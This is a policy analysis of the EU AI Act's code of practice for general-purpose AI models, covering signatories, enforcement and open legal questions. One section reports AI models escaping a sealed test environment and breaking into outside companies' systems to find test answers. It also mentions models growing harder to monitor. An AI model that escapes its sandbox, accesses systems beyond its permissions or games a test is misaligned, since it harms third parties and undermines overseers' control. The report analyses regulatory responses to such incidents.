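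The AI Act did not make the code's validity depend on signatures, and at the time the Commission could still have given it general validity. A stricter code would have been harder to adopt, because the Commission would have had to persuade the chairs to toughen it or reject their work and write its own rules. Either way, it would have needed an implementing act, overseen by national representatives, to bind companies that had not signed. France, Germany and Italy had argued for self-regulation in 2023, so their support for a tougher text was far from certain.

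Article 56(9) allowed the Commission to set common rules if the code was unfinished or inadequate, but did not require it to. Companies' refusal to sign was not one of those conditions. Nemitz and Oueslati therefore went too far when they wrote that the Commission would have to propose alternative rules if the big companies did not adhere. The fallback was useful against companies that tried to delay the drafting, but of little use against companies that refused to sign a finished code.

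They also predicted that refusing would be risky in American courts. If an AI model caused serious harm, a judge might treat the company's failure to follow the code as negligence and award punitive damages. But a court would presumably care more about what the company did to prevent the harm than about whether it had signed the code, so a company that refused but had equally good safeguards should have a defence.

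Others had the opposite worry, that few companies would sign. Bertuzzi warned that if companies could sign only parts of the code, all the key providers might opt out of the measures on copyright or on risk. That part would then have "no significance", and the EU would lose its chance to set an international benchmark. He expected the Commission to allow partial signatures only as a last resort.

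A chapter would still have some effect on firms that do not sign it, because the Commission suggests that they justify their own methods with a "gap analysis", which compares those methods with the code's measures. Even Meta may therefore have to go through the code measure by measure, and the AI Office can ask about each difference.

In practice, however, the AI Office would have had a much harder job without signatories. It was short of staff, and it would have had to judge a different method of compliance from each leading developer instead of checking them all against a common text. In July 2025, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had been looking for a manager for its AI safety unit for almost a year and had not found a lead scientist. This shortage is a better reason to want signatures than the political one.

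The collapse that Bertuzzi feared did not happen either. The Commission let companies opt out of whole chapters, but xAI was the only large developer on its list to do so. The prospect of losing the benefits of signing may have deterred the others, or they may not have wanted to reject copyright rules publicly.

Chatham House made a different case for accepting a compromise in August 2025, arguing that the code, despite its faults, could help other governments decide how to regulate advanced AI, partly because they could learn from how it was drafted. It took the signatures as evidence that companies would complain about European rules but mostly try to comply with them. Bertuzzi suggested that the code could have effects abroad even if no other government copied it, because changing a model for one market is expensive, so a developer that alters its model or testing for Europe may do the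 same everywhere.

That mechanism depends on companies following the code, whereas other governments can borrow from the text even if nobody has signed it. Chatham House was making a forecast and gave no example of a government that had used the code. The EU's own diplomacy had made little progress by November 2026. The Commission was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI after failing to win over President Trump, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

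We can't tell from the signatures alone whether the chairs conceded more than they needed to. A company that signed found the final code no worse than not signing, but it might have accepted a stricter one. There is some evidence that the companies could have accepted more. Their trade associations opposed outside evaluation to the end, yet within weeks most of the large developers had signed a text that included it. On copyright, where the chairs conceded much more, nobody knows whether the same companies would have refused to sign the stricter version.

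Companies that signed still face questions from the Commission. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk. Serious incidents would justify such questions to any provider. But if signatories come to think that they receive as much scrutiny as everyone else, companies will lose one of the main reasons to sign.

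The companies will have to decide again. The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. It will invite signatories to sign any updated text, and they can then make the same threat as in 2025. The Commission can no longer give the code general validity over their objections, but it can now fine a provider whose own method of compliance falls short.

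## What has the AI code changed since it took effect?

The clearest change is that signatories whose models carry systemic risk have promised to send the AI Office their safety frameworks, a report on each new model and an account of any serious incident. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to demand more. It is much harder to show that the code has made developers more careful, because most of these documents are confidential, the leading developers had safety frameworks before the code existed, and Meta, which refused to sign, does better than some signatories in outside assessments.

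### What outsiders can see

The European Commission's website lists the companies that signed the code, but not what each has submitted. An outsider can't tell how many model reports the AI Office has received, how thorough they are, or whether a company has reported an incident.

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which are policies for managing risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

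Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. A company's description of its own compliance is weak evidence, but it gives critics specific claims to check.

There is even less evidence on copyright. In Measure 1.3(4), signatories promise to publish information about their web crawlers and to notify rightsholders automatically when that information changes. This commitment is firmer than the one in the March 2025 draft. The AI Office discussed the measure with signatories in July 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Nobody seems to have published an independent check of whether signatories keep this promise or follow the rest of the copyright chapter.

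### How signatories compare with the companies that stayed out

There is no independent audit of compliance with the code either. Two assessments cover some of what an audit would. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company had defined the most risk it would accept. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave lower marks for phrases like "may consider". They noted that their criteria resembled parts of the code, but they did not map the criteria onto it.

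Seven of the 12 companies have signed at least part of the AI code. Their median score is 18%, against 16% for the five that have not. Both figures are low because the researchers chose an ambitious standard. Even a company that combined the best practice of all its peers would have scored only 54%.

The study took the documents at face value, so a company could score well without doing what it had written, or score badly despite good internal practice. The study is also early. It assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which was written before the code was finished.

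The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, ten months after the AI Act's duties began to apply. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and harm already done.

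| Company | AI code | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 20% | C |
| Meta | Not signed | 21% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not signed | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba | Not signed | No framework | D- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No framework | F |
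| Mistral | Signed | No framework | F |

Signatories took the top three places and the last one. At a 2024 international summit in Seoul, Mistral had promised to publish a framework, but it had not done so. This does not breach the code, which requires frameworks only from providers of models with systemic risk and lets them keep most of the contents from the public. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a company's safety work from the fact that it has signed.

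The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody else can reproduce the results. Some indicators also reward companies for agreeing with the institute's outlook, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence or answered the institute's own survey. Signing the AI code is itself an indicator, which slightly favours signatories.

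No signatory improved its grade between the December 2025 edition and this one. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta, which did not sign the code, rose from D to D+. The institute also added indicators on major incidents and military use, which may explain some of the changes. The changes are too small to be good evidence that the code failed, but they also don't suggest that it worked.

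The AI Act also binds Meta, which did not sign the code, so comparing Meta with the signatories can show at most what signing adds to the law.

### What would the firms have done anyway?

Much of what the code asks for seems to predate it. The 12 safety frameworks grew out of promises made in Seoul more than a year before the final code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with what leading companies had already committed to or done voluntarily. Some overlap was inevitable because the code's chairs had drawn on the same practices.

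A Californian law, SB 53, also makes the EU code's effect harder to isolate. It requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate their own. The EU code's publication requirements are much weaker. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so the Californian law probably did more than the EU code to prompt that document. The AI Safety Index noted that five companies, including Meta, had published fuller frameworks, and attributed this to approaching deadlines in both California and the EU.

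The code could make more difference where companies have been worst at keeping voluntary promises. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had kept earlier pledges best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The code devotes a commitment to security, but the AI Office is the only outside body with a right to see how well signatories carry it out.

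Some voluntary promises have weakened since the code took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Three of the four had signed the code, under which signatories should proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each writes its own criteria.

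Some companies now use "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow them to release a riskier model if a competitor has already released something comparable, on the argument that their own model adds little to the danger. In July 2026 the AI Office told the Signatory Taskforce that providers could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedural safeguards (Uuk's newsletter).

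This is one of the few public examples of the AI Office using the code to limit a company's own policy. Only insiders discussed how to interpret the code. The campaigners who complained about closed workshops in 2024 had no part in the discussion, though the office published a summary.

The newer marking code has had a more visible effect. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act, and said other developers that had signed the marking code would do the same. Putting a statistical watermark in ordinary text attracts few customers and draws some complaints, so several competitors probably would not have adopted one at the same time without the law.

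### Enforcement since August 2026

During the lenient first year, which ended in August 2026, the AI Office worked mainly through "technical compliance dialogues". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, it planned to continue these after August and to use formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself. Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 lets it fine providers, including for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

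The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, wrote that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was not as simple as the title suggested. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the regulator, so he has first-hand knowledge but also an interest in making the process sound demanding. In his account, the office now expects a provider to have checked whether its models fall under the rules, prepared its documentation and either signed the code or found another way to cover its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55.

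The AI Office has also opened three channels for outside information, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected breach within the office's remit. Companies that build on someone else's model can report shortcomings in its developer's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. People who work with AI providers can report wrongdoing confidentially.

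Apart from these channels, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies choose to write in their reports. An engineer could tell the office that a developer skipped a test, which the developer's model report would not mention.

The office has few people to follow up such leads. In late July, the unit responsible for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI safety unit had about 40 people by late September, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The two figures may be different estimates. These few dozen officials have to test models, investigate incidents, and read the frameworks and model reports of some of the world's richest companies. They now have a lead scientific adviser, after the Commission's long search in 2025 for a lead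 scientist.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal cases or fines under these rules. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation. The Commission took two years from opening its inquiry into X to fining the company under the DSA. Nobody yet knows what the AI Office will treat as a serious breach, or how much weight it will give to whether the company signed the code.

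### The July 2026 break-in as a test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for answers to the test they were taking. One was OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was more powerful and unreleased, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Anthropic later acknowledged that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

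Both companies had signed the code, and its safety chapter seems to cover this sort of event well. Cyberattacks and loss of control are two of the four risks that every signatory must address. Signatories are supposed to manage these risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the code requires strong cybersecurity and extensive safeguards against misuse, while the AI Act itself gives little attention to the malicious use of agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps).

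Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act, the law behind the code, applied to the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the break-in counts as part of such a test, OpenAI may have fallen short of its promises under the code without breaching any duty for which the Commission could fine it.

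There are two good arguments that it did. First, the exclusion does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and a model that is attacking another company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. OpenAI could answer that this phrase refers to trials a developer deliberately conducts in the outside world, while this was an escape. Second, Sol had apparently been released by then, so this was not pre-market testing. That argument depends on whether OpenAI offered this version in the EU. The Commission declined to comment when asked in September which versions were available there, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

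The timing also protects OpenAI, because the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August, after the break-in, and it generally can't fine firms for earlier conduct. The Commission could more easily pursue a failure that continued after that date, such as inadequate security or a missing report.

It is not known whether OpenAI told the AI Office before it told the public. The lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and he urged the office to use its powers more actively. Even if he is right about that, OpenAI may have met the five-day limit, which runs only from when a company knows that its model was involved. But a regulator can do little to contain an emergency if it learns of it at the same time as the public.

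The Commission took a firmer tone in the autumn. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers "to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny reported that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were among those sent in August or came later.

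In November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

Lawmakers have criticised both the pace of enforcement and the law itself. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI. Other members have proposed adding liability rules to the Act. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the Parliament, called on EU leaders to have the Act and the code fully enforced, with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also wanted officials to be able to check what companies declare about matters such as computing power and test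 results.

That last request addresses the main weakness the July incident exposed. The code relies on companies to find problems in their own models, judge how serious they are and report them. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that this much discretion, combined with a regulator that checks only occasionally, suits agents poorly because agents can act faster than anyone can review a document. More staff would help the AI Office review documents, but even a much larger office could not watch every internal test.

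### Energy figures and unclear responsibilities

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into energy reporting, case 3162/2025/MIK, on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The complaint was that the code excuses providers from some of the energy records that the AI Act requires.

If the complaint is right, a signatory could follow the code exactly and still fail to comply with the law, because a voluntary code can't remove a legal duty. Fining that signatory would seem unfair, since the Commission had assessed the code as adequate. But letting signatories omit a figure that companies outside the code have to supply would be unfair to those companies.

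The Commission's position is that it could judge the code only as a whole. This has some logic, because officials who could rewrite single measures would undermine the independence of the chairs. But the Commission also says that the AI Office may issue guidance on concepts in the code, and the Office could have used such guidance to explain when a provider must still supply an energy figure.

The European Ombudsman also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the code general validity, as the complainant had suggested. In July 2026 the legislators removed the Commission's power to do so, which made the question irrelevant. No outcome of the inquiry seems to be public.

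Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, is difficult to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, is devoted to what it means. Measure 8.1 requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance that the system works. In a large company these might fall to a committee of the board, the executives in charge of a model, a chief risk officer and the internal auditors. Measure 8.2 requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for these responsibilities, and Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture".

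The study interprets the measures as a court might, by their wording, context and purpose, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and ends with a checklist for companies. The checklist is not binding, but a signatory that ignores it may have to explain why.

This guidance was overdue, coming 15 months after the code and nearly three months after the Commission could start issuing fines. Companies also needed guidance on internal oversight more than on almost any other topic. In the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025, the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in any detail. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. However, a company can announce a new committee quickly, and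 only inspections or whistleblowers will show whether the committee has ever stopped a release.

### How the code can be revised

The AI Office can update the code when technology or risks change, or when experience with the AI Act shows a need for changes. It has promised regular reviews and may also propose what the European Commission calls "a streamlined process" for updates.

The Commission has not said who would write updates to the code. Its published answers don't mention new chairs, a plenary or a public consultation. As in 2024, the AI Office would decide whether campaigners had access. A faster procedure would suit a field where models can become outdated within months, but it would favour organisations that can respond at short notice.

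The Signatory Taskforce is the most convenient place to discuss changes, because its members already meet to talk about applying the code. Others could draw on newer bodies, such as the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests. In November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs, including Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch, which had criticised the code's third draft. There is also a Scientific Panel of experts and the AI Board. None of these bodies has a stated right to write the text.

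A signatory that preferred the 2025 text could decline to sign a new version. The Commission has not explained whether such a company could still rely on the old version or would have to prove its compliance in the same way as Meta.
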